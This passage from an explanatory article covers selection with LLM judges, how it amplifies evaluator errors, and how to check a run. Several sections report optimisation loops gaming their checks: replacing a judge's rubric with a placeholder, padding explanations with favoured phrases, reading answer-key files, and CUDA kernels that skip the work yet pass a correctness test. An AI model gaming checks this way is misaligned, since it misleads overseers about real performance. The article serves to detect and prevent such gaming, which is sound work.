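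The survivors score 2.42 points above average, but 0.81 of that is luck, which disappears when the reviewers score the offspring. The lasting rise is 1.62 points, half of it polish. After three rounds like this, the average plan is 2.4 points better and 2.4 points more polished, so anyone who looks only at the scores sees an improvement of 4.8 points.

A larger panel makes both quality and polish rise faster. Averaging nine reviewers with independent noise cuts the noise variance from 1 to 1/9 and the standard deviation of the score to 1.45. Quality and polish then each rise by 0.96 per round, so reducing the noise speeds up the growth of the error as much as it speeds up progress.

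### When scores rise and quality falls

The clinic still gets better plans in this example, but it can get worse ones if polish comes at the expense of quality and reviewers give polish a lot of weight. For example, an honest plan might say that text reminders will reach only two-thirds of patients. A plan that says it will end missed appointments reads better but leaves the clinic unprepared.

Suppose polish counts 1.5 times as much as quality in the score, and polish and quality have a correlation of −0.8. The covariance of quality with the score is now 1 − 1.5 × 0.8 = −0.2, so selecting for high scores lowers average quality. The table shows the average changes per round when the program keeps the top 20%.

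| Weight and correlation of polish | Reviewers | Quality | Polish | Lasting rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1, uncorrelated with quality | 1 | +0.81 | +0.81 | +1.62 |
| Weight 1, uncorrelated with quality | 9 | +0.96 | +0.96 | +1.93 |
| Weight 1.5, correlation −0.8 | 1 | −0.21 | +0.72 | +0.87 |
| Weight 1.5, correlation −0.8 | 9 | −0.29 | +1.00 | +1.21 |

In the third row, the score climbs steadily while the plans get worse. In the fourth, the larger panel makes them worse faster.

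This outcome requires fairly extreme conditions. When quality and polish have the same spread, quality falls only if the weight reviewers give polish relative to quality, multiplied by the strength of the negative correlation between the two, exceeds 1. Reviewers therefore have to care more about polish than about quality, and the trade-off between the two has to be steep. In milder cases, quality still rises, but more slowly than one would expect from the scores.

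### What the model assumes

These figures are based on four assumptions: the traits follow bell curves, offspring inherit their parents' full lead in both traits, rewriting restores the original spread every round, and reviewers keep weighing the traits the same way.

In practice, offspring probably inherit some traits more reliably than others. A model can copy tidy headings perfectly, but its rewrite may lose a good fit between the phone calls and the receptionists' shifts. If offspring keep all of the lead in polish but only half the lead in quality, the first row of the table becomes +0.40 for quality and +0.81 for polish.

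If rewriting adds no new variety, progress in both quality and polish slows. Selection also creates a negative correlation between them, because a low-quality plan needs a lot of polish to survive. If the two traits start out uncorrelated, their correlation among the survivors is −0.35 with one reviewer and −0.59 with nine. With one reviewer, each trait would gain only about 0.5 in the second round. The negative correlation can't make quality fall by itself, because it weakens the link between quality and score without reversing it.

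When the distributions aren't bell curves, an error can take over suddenly. Suppose one output in a thousand contains a trick that always gets the top score. A best-of-16 run would pick it less than 2% of the time. But if each round keeps the top 20% of a large population and the offspring copy the trick, it becomes five times as common each round and fills the population after five rounds.

Reviewers may also become less accurate as the candidates change. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies this as a key trigger of failure in training, where a model gradually moves away from the kind of output its evaluator could judge reliably. Similarly, reviewers who judge ordinary plans well may misjudge plans produced by ten rounds of selection. Some errors, however, have a natural limit. Once every plan has perfect headings, headings no longer affect which plan wins.

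### Progress that exists only in the scores

In October 2026, Hu and Tang measured how far a loop's own scores can drift from real performance. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, seeing four examples of their failures each time. The loop tested four rewrites on a fixed set of questions and adopted the best one if it scored higher than the current version. The tasks were school maths, classifying questions by topic and sorting bank customers' queries. Hu and Tang measured real performance by accuracy on another 600 questions per task.

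The answers to these questions are either right or wrong, so no reviewer's taste affects the scores. The errors come from using few questions. Because the loop reuses the same questions every round, this noise acts like a shared bias. Instructions that happen to suit those questions keep their advantage in every later comparison.

Most of the proposed changes did harm. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped a lot, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace. Later rewrites lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the model and task.

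Hu and Tang fixed the plan for the main study in advance, with eight runs for each of four combinations of model and task. When the loop selected on 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the outside questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The larger set also led to better instructions for classifying questions, raising the real gain from about 14 points to 24 with the smaller model and 20 with the larger one. It made no clear difference in school maths.

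False progress is most striking when there is little real progress left to make. The table shows the gains with 16 selection questions in newer experiments, some of which use GEPA, an established program that evolves prompts.

| Search | Task | Gain in the loop's score | Gain on outside questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop, good starting instructions | Classifying questions | 12.5 | −2.2 |
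| Simple loop, good starting instructions | Bank queries | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| GEPA, basic starting prompt | Classifying questions | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, basic starting prompt | Bank queries | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, starting from its own best prompt | Classifying questions | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, starting from its own best prompt | Bank queries | 25.0 | 4.1 |

Demanding stronger evidence before accepting a change did not reliably give better results over whole runs than accepting any measured gain. Strict rules block some of the few good changes along with the harmful ones. Hu and Tang tried a standard significance test, a threshold calibrated on pilot runs, and a rule that picked the winner on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half. The significance test did worst, giving up 7 to 12 points of real improvement on question classification. With 16 questions, the other two finished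 about two points behind accepting any gain on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

The simple rule may also be stricter than it looks, because if the current instructions scored high partly through luck, a new version has to beat that lucky score. Hu and Tang offer this as a possible explanation but did not isolate its effect.

Using fresh questions every round removes that protection, and in theory a loop can get steadily worse while every change it accepts appears to be an improvement. Suppose every proposed change lowers accuracy by one point, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. At least one of four proposals will look like an improvement in 89% of rounds. On average, the loop then loses about 0.9 points of true accuracy per round, while each accepted change appears to add about 5 points.

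The experiments, which reused their questions, do not show such a steady decline. The closest case was sorting bank queries, where runs with 16 questions finished an average of 0.6 points below their starting accuracy while their own scores rose by 12.5 points. A loss that small could be chance, so the evidence that selection inflates scores is much stronger than the evidence that it lowers accuracy.

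### Searches that found the evaluator's weak spots

Adding test questions reduces this kind of error but doesn't correct a reviewer who consistently prefers the wrong thing. In September 2026, Wahi described several loops that exploited consistent errors in their evaluation.

In one case, a model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of an LLM judge that rated software from 1 to 5, and the loop kept whichever version brought the ratings closest to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. Without criteria, the judge wrote prose containing no ratings, and the program that read its output filled in a 3 for each missing one. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the original judge's mix of 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the placeholder as its best version. A person discovered the problem during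 an audit.

In another loop, an LLM judge checked whether an agent's explanations of contract problems matched those of human reviewers. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain phrases. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of them, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent had become no better at finding problems in contracts. This closely matches the model above. The phrases correspond to polish, because the judge overrated them and a prompt could reproduce them perfectly.

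In a third loop, a software bug had labelled a contract in the reference answers as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. When the agent correctly pointed out the missing clauses, the judge marked this as an error, and the optimiser removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt. If Wahi had run the test only once, the bad label would have lowered the agent's score by one point, but the loop made the agent permanently less able to check contracts.

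Agents in some early tests could also open files that contained the expected answers. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% when Wahi removed their access to files.

Wahi concludes that optimisation steers outputs towards an evaluator's errors instead of averaging the errors out. The cases support this for errors that are consistent and that rewriting an output can exploit. They don't show how often it happens, because they come from one developer's systems and used test sets of 9 to 100 items. Only the failure involving favoured phrases came from a reviewer's taste. The others came from the scoring software, a wrong label and badly protected files, so a better panel of reviewers would not have prevented them.

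*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects similar accounts from other researchers. One concerns ACES, a 2024 system that generates programming puzzles. It is designed to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of ten skills, and a second model labels each puzzle with the skills it requires. In one experiment, the generating model began adding comments to its code that listed skills such as tree traversal. The second model labeled the puzzles with those skills even when the code was simple and unrelated to them. The archive seemed to contain varied, difficult puzzles, but most of the variety was in the comments. The developers fixed this by showing the second model only the code, without the comments.

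The other account is about Rainbow Teaming, which uses evolutionary search to find prompts that make a chatbot give unsafe answers. A reward model estimated how likely each answer was to be unsafe, and the search kept the prompts with the highest estimates in an archive. After enough mutations, the prompts were so strange that they confused the reward model as well as the chatbot. They had moved outside the range in which the reward model was reliable, so it began to classify safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't produce unsafe answers. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that a judge that compared answers was harder to fool than one that scored them separately.

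### Code that passed the test without doing the work

Evolution can also exploit an exact check if the check has a gap. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system that speeds up neural networks by rewriting their operations as CUDA kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) describes how the system starts with a working kernel, asks several language models for faster versions, and uses crossover to combine earlier ones. A test runs each new kernel and compares its output with that of the original code. Only kernels that pass can supply examples for the next round.

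Sakana AI announced that 186 of 250 operations ran at least as fast as before, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times among them. For a few operations, the reported speed-up was 50 times or more. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that they were cheating. The company confirmed the problem within four days of the report's publication. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), it explained that the system had found a way to use the test's memory to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

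Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how such a trick can work on KernelBench, the set of tasks that Sakana AI used. A kernel that does nothing finishes very quickly, and it passes if the test reads its output from memory that still holds a correct result from an earlier calculation. In other cases, a model wrote a new kernel, but the program ran an existing routine instead.

A gap like this is especially dangerous in a search for speed, because a kernel that skips the work can run faster than every kernel that does it. It can then become an example for the next round. Sakana AI's system also kept an archive of finished kernels to use as examples for other tasks, so a trick could spread from one task to another.

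In September 2025, the company published a more careful study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks with known loopholes, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some of the kernels that exploited loopholes had seemed to run 50 to 120 times faster.

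Many of the loopholes were in the tasks. KernelBench tested each kernel with only one configuration of inputs, so a kernel could pass without working in general. Some tasks had outputs so small that rounding errors could dominate the comparison. If the correct output is always almost zero, a kernel that returns zeros can pass. Lange, Sun and colleagues built stricter tests with varied inputs and starting conditions, and the same evolutionary method still found real speed-ups of up to 2.5 times.

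Dharna and colleagues recount a case from 2001 that involved no language model. Biologists were studying small computer programs that copied themselves with random changes. They wanted to prevent the programs from copying themselves faster, so they tested each new variant in isolation and discarded any that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway. The programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs used in the test. Random changes and selection alone produced this behavior, so a search can end up with deceptive candidates even when the model generating them isn't deceptive.

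### Scoring a population on agreement

An evaluator with no link to the truth at all is the extreme case. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, simulated it with a population of 60 simple agents. Each agent had twelve traits whose value depended on the others, so that a good combination was hard to find. The agents evolved for 80 rounds, with this score:

score = g × true quality + (1 − g) × agreement with the rest of the population

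The full system, which included some true quality in the score, combined the traits of good parents (crossover) and protected unusual agents, came close to the best possible combination. When Gilestro removed true quality from the score by setting g to zero, the agents agreed almost completely on one poor combination. Removing crossover or the protection for unusual agents also led to worse results, though in different ways.

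Gilestro acknowledges that the version without true quality fails by construction, since a rule that rewards agreement will produce agreement. The more useful result is that crossover and diversity did not prevent this failure. They help a population find high-scoring combinations, but in this version a high score gave no information about quality.

LLM reviewers have a good deal of knowledge about the world, so a real panel is somewhere between the two versions. It moves towards pure agreement if the reviewers and the writer are the same model, or if candidates score well mainly because they resemble the others. Updating the reviewers during a run doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* recommends updating evaluators along with the model they judge, but warns that the two can settle on shared errors unless outside preferences or real competition between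 them keeps the evaluator accurate.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) see the same pattern in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. They rank sources of feedback from strongest (formal proof checkers) to weakest (a model's own opinion of its work) and observe that systems with stronger feedback have shown stronger self-improvement. This is their interpretation of the literature, not a measured relationship, but it fits the cases above.

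### Evidence that judge-driven evolution can work

Two papers report that evolution guided by LLM judges works well. They differ greatly in how they measured success.

*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents MADE, a system that makes reviews less vague by splitting a request into specific requirements. A judge marks each requirement as met or not met and explains what is wrong. The system keeps four candidates, uses the better half as parents, and has a model revise them in response to the judge's comments. After three rounds, the share of requirements met on a set of software tasks had risen from 48.5% to 61.9%. On a set of difficult writing instructions, 95% of the evolved answers met every requirement, compared with 72% of single answers.

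On two other benchmarks, the judge agent that guided the evolution also gave the final scores. Its average rating for reasoning and planning tasks rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5, and its rating for charts rose from 46 to 60 out of 100. For the charts, the judge at least compared each one with a reference image. But the amplification model predicts that the selecting judge's scores will rise whether or not quality improves. Zhao and colleagues describe no independent scorer for the software tasks or the writing instructions either.

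For the software tasks, the system selected candidates by the average share of requirements met. That average rose, but the share of tasks solved completely fell from 3.64% to 1.82%. These percentages fit a drop from two tasks to one out of 55, so the fall could easily be chance. Still, there is no sign that meeting more requirements led to more finished software.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the judge was stable. Its ratings of charts barely changed when they added visual noise or raised the temperature. The judge therefore had little random error, but a judge with a consistent bias would pass the same test.

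The second paper has much better evidence. In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) evolved programs that control a shopping agent in WebShop, a simulated online store. WebShop can score how well each purchase matches the customer's request, but the researchers kept these scores out of the search and used them only to check the search afterwards.

Teng and colleagues first evolved the judge itself. They gave it shopping sessions for clothing with known results and rewrote its code and prompts over 20 rounds, which brought its scores closer to those results. They then froze the judge and used it to guide 40 rounds of evolution on other goods, such as groceries and electronics. For comparison, they also used a judge with a fixed rubric, and separately let the model that wrote the programs choose among them. The table shows results on shopping tasks not used in the search, averaged over five runs that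 started from a basic program.

| Who chose the programs | Average reward (maximum 1) | Requests met exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote them | 0.63 | 24.8% |
| Judge with a fixed rubric | 0.70 | 37.2% |
| Judge fitted to known results | 0.79 | 50.6% |

On the tasks used in the search, the basic programs had an average reward of about 0.31, and the programs evolved for 40 rounds under the fixed rubric reached 0.70. So repeated selection does not always end in exploitation, and it can produce large, genuine gains even with a judge that nobody has fitted to real results. Shopping probably suits this method well because the record of a session shows most of what matters, such as whether the agent bought the right product, size and colour within the budget.

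The results with the fitted judge also show that accuracy can compound over rounds, as errors can. Runs with the fitted judge earned an average reward of 0.780 on the search tasks, compared with 0.697 for runs with the fixed rubric. If the fixed-rubric runs had always returned the best program they had written, their average would have risen only to 0.705. About nine-tenths of the fitted judge's advantage therefore came from the programs written under its guidance, and the rest from a better final choice. In one case, an agent bought the right rug in the wrong size. The fixed-rubric judge flagged the size but also flagged the price, which was within the budget. An error like that can misdirect the next rewrite.

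In a second task, a program had to push a T-shaped block onto a target. The fitted judge learned the exact scoring rule from the positions of the block and the target. Programs evolved under this judge covered 77% of the target on average, compared with 62% under the fixed rubric. Because the judge had no errors left to exploit, only the model's ability to write better programs limited the results.

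JET's success depends on conditions that many tasks lack. The judge had hundreds of examples with known results, and the rule for success stayed the same when the goods changed. Teng and colleagues did not test it on tasks with a different rule or with results that the record doesn't show. The clinic's task is harder because missed appointments appear months after anyone reads the plan. If it has records of what earlier plans achieved, it could use them to correct its reviewers before the first round. Without such records, each round of breeding relies more on its three reviewers' preferences.

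## Checking whether a run worked

The winner's high score can't show that it is better than the model's first answer, because selection favours lucky and flattering candidates as well as good ones. Judging the result therefore requires evidence that the search never used. Comparisons with simpler methods should come first, because if one of them does better, the run needs no further examination.

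### Compare the winner with simpler methods

The basic check scores four outputs with the same outside measure: the run's winner, a single ordinary answer, a random candidate from the final population, and the best result of a simple method with the same budget. The clinic's three-round run used 184 calls, 40 for plans and 144 for reviews. A simple method could use 184 calls to generate 46 independent plans and review each one three times. Matching the number of tokens instead of calls is even fairer, because a crossover prompt is much longer than the original request.

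If the winner is no better than a single answer, the run was a waste. If it is no better than a random survivor, the final scoring added nothing, although earlier rounds may have improved the whole population. If the best of 46 independent plans is as good as the winner, crossover and mutation weren't worth using.

Reviewing can make the result worse than a single unreviewed answer. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), an agent fixed 32.5% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each. Discarding every attempt that an LLM reviewer considered more likely wrong than right lowered the rate to 25.1%, because the reviewer rejected some correct fixes and the agent made no second attempt to replace them.

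Few studies compare methods given equal resources, and such comparisons can overturn a claim. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that repeatedly rewrite an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model. They gave each method five attempts at each of 89 computer tasks and averaged the results over three models. The last column counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed its tests.

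| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| One attempt, revised four times | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Evolved harness | 67.4% | 79.0% |

Evolving the harness solved fewer tasks than both simple methods, with and without tests, though some of the gaps were only a few tasks. The long puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 were an exception. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it revised its harness during each game, compared with 43.3 when it revised its play under a fixed harness. Wang and colleagues suggest that the method suits such games because they are hard and unfamiliar and give detailed feedback.

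### Score the start and the end on fresh items

If a run produces something reusable, such as a prompt or a program, the tester should score the starting and final versions on items the search never used for selection. The difference is the real gain. The result is bad if the score rose 15 points during the run but only 2 on the fresh items.

Hu and Tang checked 151 runs that had selected instructions using 16 questions. The gains measured during the runs were too high by 10.8 points on average, with a typical error of 15.5 points. Scoring the starting and selected instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. This took 128 evaluations, about a tenth of the number a run had used to score candidates. The typical error was 10.7 points with 16 fresh questions and 4.4 points with 128.

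The true gain in these runs averaged 6.2 points, so a single check with 64 questions often can't distinguish a real improvement from none. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points requires a few hundred questions.

The evolved harnesses failed this kind of check too. Wang and colleagues evolved them on 45 tasks, used another 10 to choose the best one, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

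Fresh items also have to differ in content from the old ones. Hu and Tang found twelve questions that appeared word for word in both their held-out set and the pool that supplied selection questions. Removing them did not change the conclusions, but searching for duplicate text takes little effort. A set also stops being fresh once anyone uses its results to choose between versions.

The clinic has only one request, so it has no further items to test. It needs a measure that the search did not use, such as the judgement of staff who have not seen the scores.

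### Have people compare winners and losers

For open-ended work, the tester should randomly sample candidates that the reviewers selected and candidates they rejected, pair them, and ask people which of each pair is better. The raters should not know which candidate won, and the order within each pair should be random. If they prefer the winners only about half the time, the reviewers' choices match people's preferences no better than chance. If people can also score every candidate for a request, the tester can calculate the reviewers' recovery, which is the share of the possible gain from selection that the reviewers achieved.

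The losing candidates should be rated too, because good ratings for the winners alone could mean that all the candidates were good. Rating the losers can also reveal a useful kind of answer that the reviewers consistently reject.

A second LLM is a poor substitute for the human raters. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts checked maths answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. They found more wrong answers among those that had taken many attempts, and LLM judges underestimated the error. It therefore makes sense to oversample answers that took many attempts, then weight the results so that these answers don't count too much in the overall estimate.

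### How many labelled pairs are enough?

Suppose people really do prefer the run's output to an ordinary answer 60% of the time. With 30 pairs, the expected result is 18 wins, but tossing a coin gives 18 or more wins 18% of the time. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting the preference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, needs roughly this many pairs, where w is the true win rate:

pairs = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w))) / (w − 0.5)]²

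For w = 0.6, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 194 pairs, so 200 is a sensible target. With 200 pairs, chance alone would produce 100 wins on average, with a standard deviation of 7, so at least 115 wins would count as evidence of a preference. If the true rate is 60%, the test will produce at least 115 wins about 79% of the time.

Smaller effects take many more pairs to detect. Detecting a win rate of 70% takes about 47 pairs, while detecting one of 55% takes about 780.

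The pairs should come from different requests. If 200 pairs come from 20 requests, and results within a request have a correlation of 0.3, they carry as much information as 54 independent pairs. This calculation uses the same formula as a panel's effective number of votes.

The clinic could test its procedure on past requests, but only a weaker check is available for the current one. If ten staff members independently compare the winning plan with a random first-round plan, at least nine must prefer the winner for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Even then, the result shows only what the staff prefer. A trial will show whether the plan reduces missed appointments.

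### Track length, formatting and variety

In every round, the program should record the average word count, the number of headings and bullet points, and the number of distinct main ideas. A better plan may need more detail, so growing length isn't necessarily a fault. But a rise in scores is a warning sign if it disappears when comparing candidates of similar length.

For example, suppose the clinic's average score rises from 6.0 to 7.5 while the average plan grows from 400 to 800 words. If 600-word plans score about 6.8 in both the first and the last round, length could explain the whole rise. The same reviewers should score old and new plans together for this comparison, since their standards may shift between rounds.

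Some loss of variety is normal as weak ideas drop out. It becomes a concern if every survivor rests on one idea and outside raters like the discarded ideas just as much. Scanning for repeated wording can also reveal a phrase that selection has spread. Wahi uses a similar scan to detect memorisation, flagging any stretch of about ten or more words that a proposed prompt has copied from a training case, and any name that appears in only one case.

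### Rescore the winner with another kind of reviewer

A reviewer that took no part in the run should score the whole pool, including the winner. The winner's rank is more useful than its score, because the reviewer might score every candidate highly. If the winner falls to the middle of the pool, its lead probably came from the original panel's preferences or from luck.

The new reviewer should work differently from the earlier ones, because similar reviewers can accept the same wrong answers. In data that Iyengar analysed, eight LLM judges checked answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the judges. A ninth judge of the same kind would probably accept many of them too. A person, a calculation or a search of the records would provide more independent evidence.

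When reviewers disagree, you can't tell from the disagreement which one is right. Weaver, a system that combines many weak checkers into one score, chose correct answers 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, while the LLM judges did so about 81% of the time. On the GPQA science questions, Weaver was right only about 43% of the time, which was worse than calling one judge once. So a reviewer that works well on one task still needs to be tested on the next.

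### Safeguards inside the run

The checks so far take place after a run, but Wahi, whose loops had learned to exploit their evaluators, also built safeguards into the run itself. In this system, PROCTOR, LLMs improve an agent's instructions, but no part can both propose a change and apply it. One model diagnoses failures, a second writes a small edit, and a third reviews it. None of the three has tools or access to files. A separate coordinating agent runs the tests and applies approved changes.

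Each edit must pass simple mechanical rules before it reaches the LLM reviewer, which cannot overrule them. An edit fails if it adds more than one example, changes too many instructions, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format. After applying an edit, the coordinator reruns the tests and reverts the edit if the pass rate has fallen.

The coordinator also sets aside a frozen group of test cases at the start. The models that propose changes never see these cases, and only the overall pass rate on them is reported. In the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 frozen ones. This is encouraging, though the gain on the frozen cases amounts to only two more passes.

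Another safeguard is to plant a test case that no honest candidate can pass. The idea came from a contract test that accidentally required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious legal violation. Agents that had found the answer key were exposed when they passed it. A perfect score on a test set that includes such a case is therefore a reason to look for cheating.

Wahi reports thirteen interventions in about fifty rounds.

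| Reason for stopping or reversing a change | Times |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder had replaced the rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed the impossible case | 1 |

The list somewhat overstates how well the safeguards worked. Both rejections for too many examples happened because the writer's instructions allowed three examples while the mechanical rule allowed one. Wahi also credits a human audit with finding the placeholder.

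Six harmful edits got past both the mechanical rules and the LLM reviewer. One lowered a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3% before the coordinator reversed it. Repeating the tests was therefore the most productive safeguard, but it depends on the tests being sound. For example, an edit that fills explanations with phrases the judge scores highly would raise the pass rate and be kept. Wahi also warns that a writer with three attempts to pass review may learn what the reviewer tends to accept, and that a careful cheat could fail the planted case on purpose.

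These safeguards take little compute. In one run, diagnosing, writing and reviewing took about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests took about 45 million. For its planted case, the clinic could add a well-written plan that depends on staff it does not have. If the reviewers put that plan in the top quarter, their scores should not decide the result.

### Imperfect tests limit the value of more attempts

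When a system retries until an answer passes a test, the answer it accepts can still be wrong. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) accepted programs that passed the original tests of the HumanEval coding benchmark, then judged them with a much larger set of tests. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers from a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

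Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger set more often. Many weaker models could not match a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their passing programs were wrong.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for this limit. Let a be the chance that one attempt is correct and passes, and s the chance that it passes at all. If the program returns a random passing answer after N attempts, its chance of success on that task is:

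success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Suppose 10% of attempts are correct, and the test accepts every correct attempt and 5% of wrong ones. Then a = 0.10 and s = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145. Fifty attempts almost certainly include a correct one, but the chance of returning a correct one can't exceed 0.10 / 0.145, or 69%. On a harder task where only 1% of attempts are correct, the limit is 17%. This is why answers that pass only after many attempts deserve more suspicion.

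A test that rejects correct answers does less harm than one that accepts wrong answers, since another attempt may pass. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a common maths scorer that looks for one fixed phrase before the answer and marks many correct solutions wrong because they use other words.

Iyengar also found that the share of wrong programs that pass the tests rises with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the result for weaker models, which measures the share of passing programs that are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, 15% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, only 3% of its passing programs are wrong. The pass rate of wrong programs still needs remeasuring whenever the model changes.

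Experts can estimate the accuracy limit of such a test by checking a random sample of the answers it accepts. If 20 out of 100 are wrong, more attempts with the same test are unlikely to push accuracy above 80%. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, accepted answers are worth using only if they are right more than 80% of the time. At that ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if the attempts were free.

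### When to stop

If the test only accepts or rejects answers, the program can stop at the first one that passes. Under Iyengar's formula, every passing answer to a task is equally likely to be right, so collecting more of them doesn't help. In simulations on programming problems, stopping this way used 5% to 25% less of the budget with about the same success rate.

A run of several rounds should have a maximum number of rounds set before it starts. Wahi's loops stop when the training pass rate has not improved for three rounds. This saves money when progress ends, but the pass rate may never plateau if the loop is exploiting its judge. Wahi therefore also logs a warning when the training score rises but the frozen score does not. With a small frozen set, one warning could be chance, but several in a row are a good reason to stop. The final decision needs another set that nobody has looked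 at during the run.

The best stopping point can come very early. When Qwen3.5-4B improved a one-sentence instruction in Hu and Tang's experiments, the first round produced 90% to 112% of the final gain, so later rounds added almost nothing on average. The clinic could reasonably stop after three rounds, or earlier if staff no longer prefer the newest top plan to the previous one in a blind comparison.

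### Choosing a procedure

A small trial with known answers is the best way to decide how to use a budget. Iyengar used such trials to choose the models, the number of attempts and how much checking to do, and the choices came within 0.8 points of the best available option on new tasks. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. With 64 candidates per question, using nine judge calls instead of one raised accuracy by 4.8 points on GPQA but made almost no difference on MATH-500.

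Without labels, the options are weaker. A vote can only return the model's most common answer, and methods that combine reviewers without labels, such as the one in *FUSE* (2026), may favour outputs that suit the reviewers' shared taste over better ones. It is therefore worth collecting even a few dozen human judgements, though a sample that small is only enough to detect large differences.

| Situation | How to select | Accept the result if | Otherwise |
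|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check available | Sample until an answer passes, and use the check's error messages to guide revisions | It also passes new, stricter tests and an inspection for loopholes | Repair the check before sampling more |
| Matchable answers, no exact check | Take a plurality vote, with the number of votes set on labelled questions | The vote beats a single answer and the best single model on fresh questions | Use the best single model, or look up the answer |
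| Open-ended text, some human labels | Use best-of-N with reviewers tested on similar candidates, and add rounds only if they win at equal cost | Blind raters prefer it to a single answer in a large enough sample | Use a single answer, or let a person choose from the pool |
| Open-ended text, no human labels | Draw a small, varied pool and use different kinds of reviewers to make a shortlist, with at most one or two rounds | A person who knows the subject finds it sound, and a small trial is possible | Treat it as a draft, and give its score no weight |
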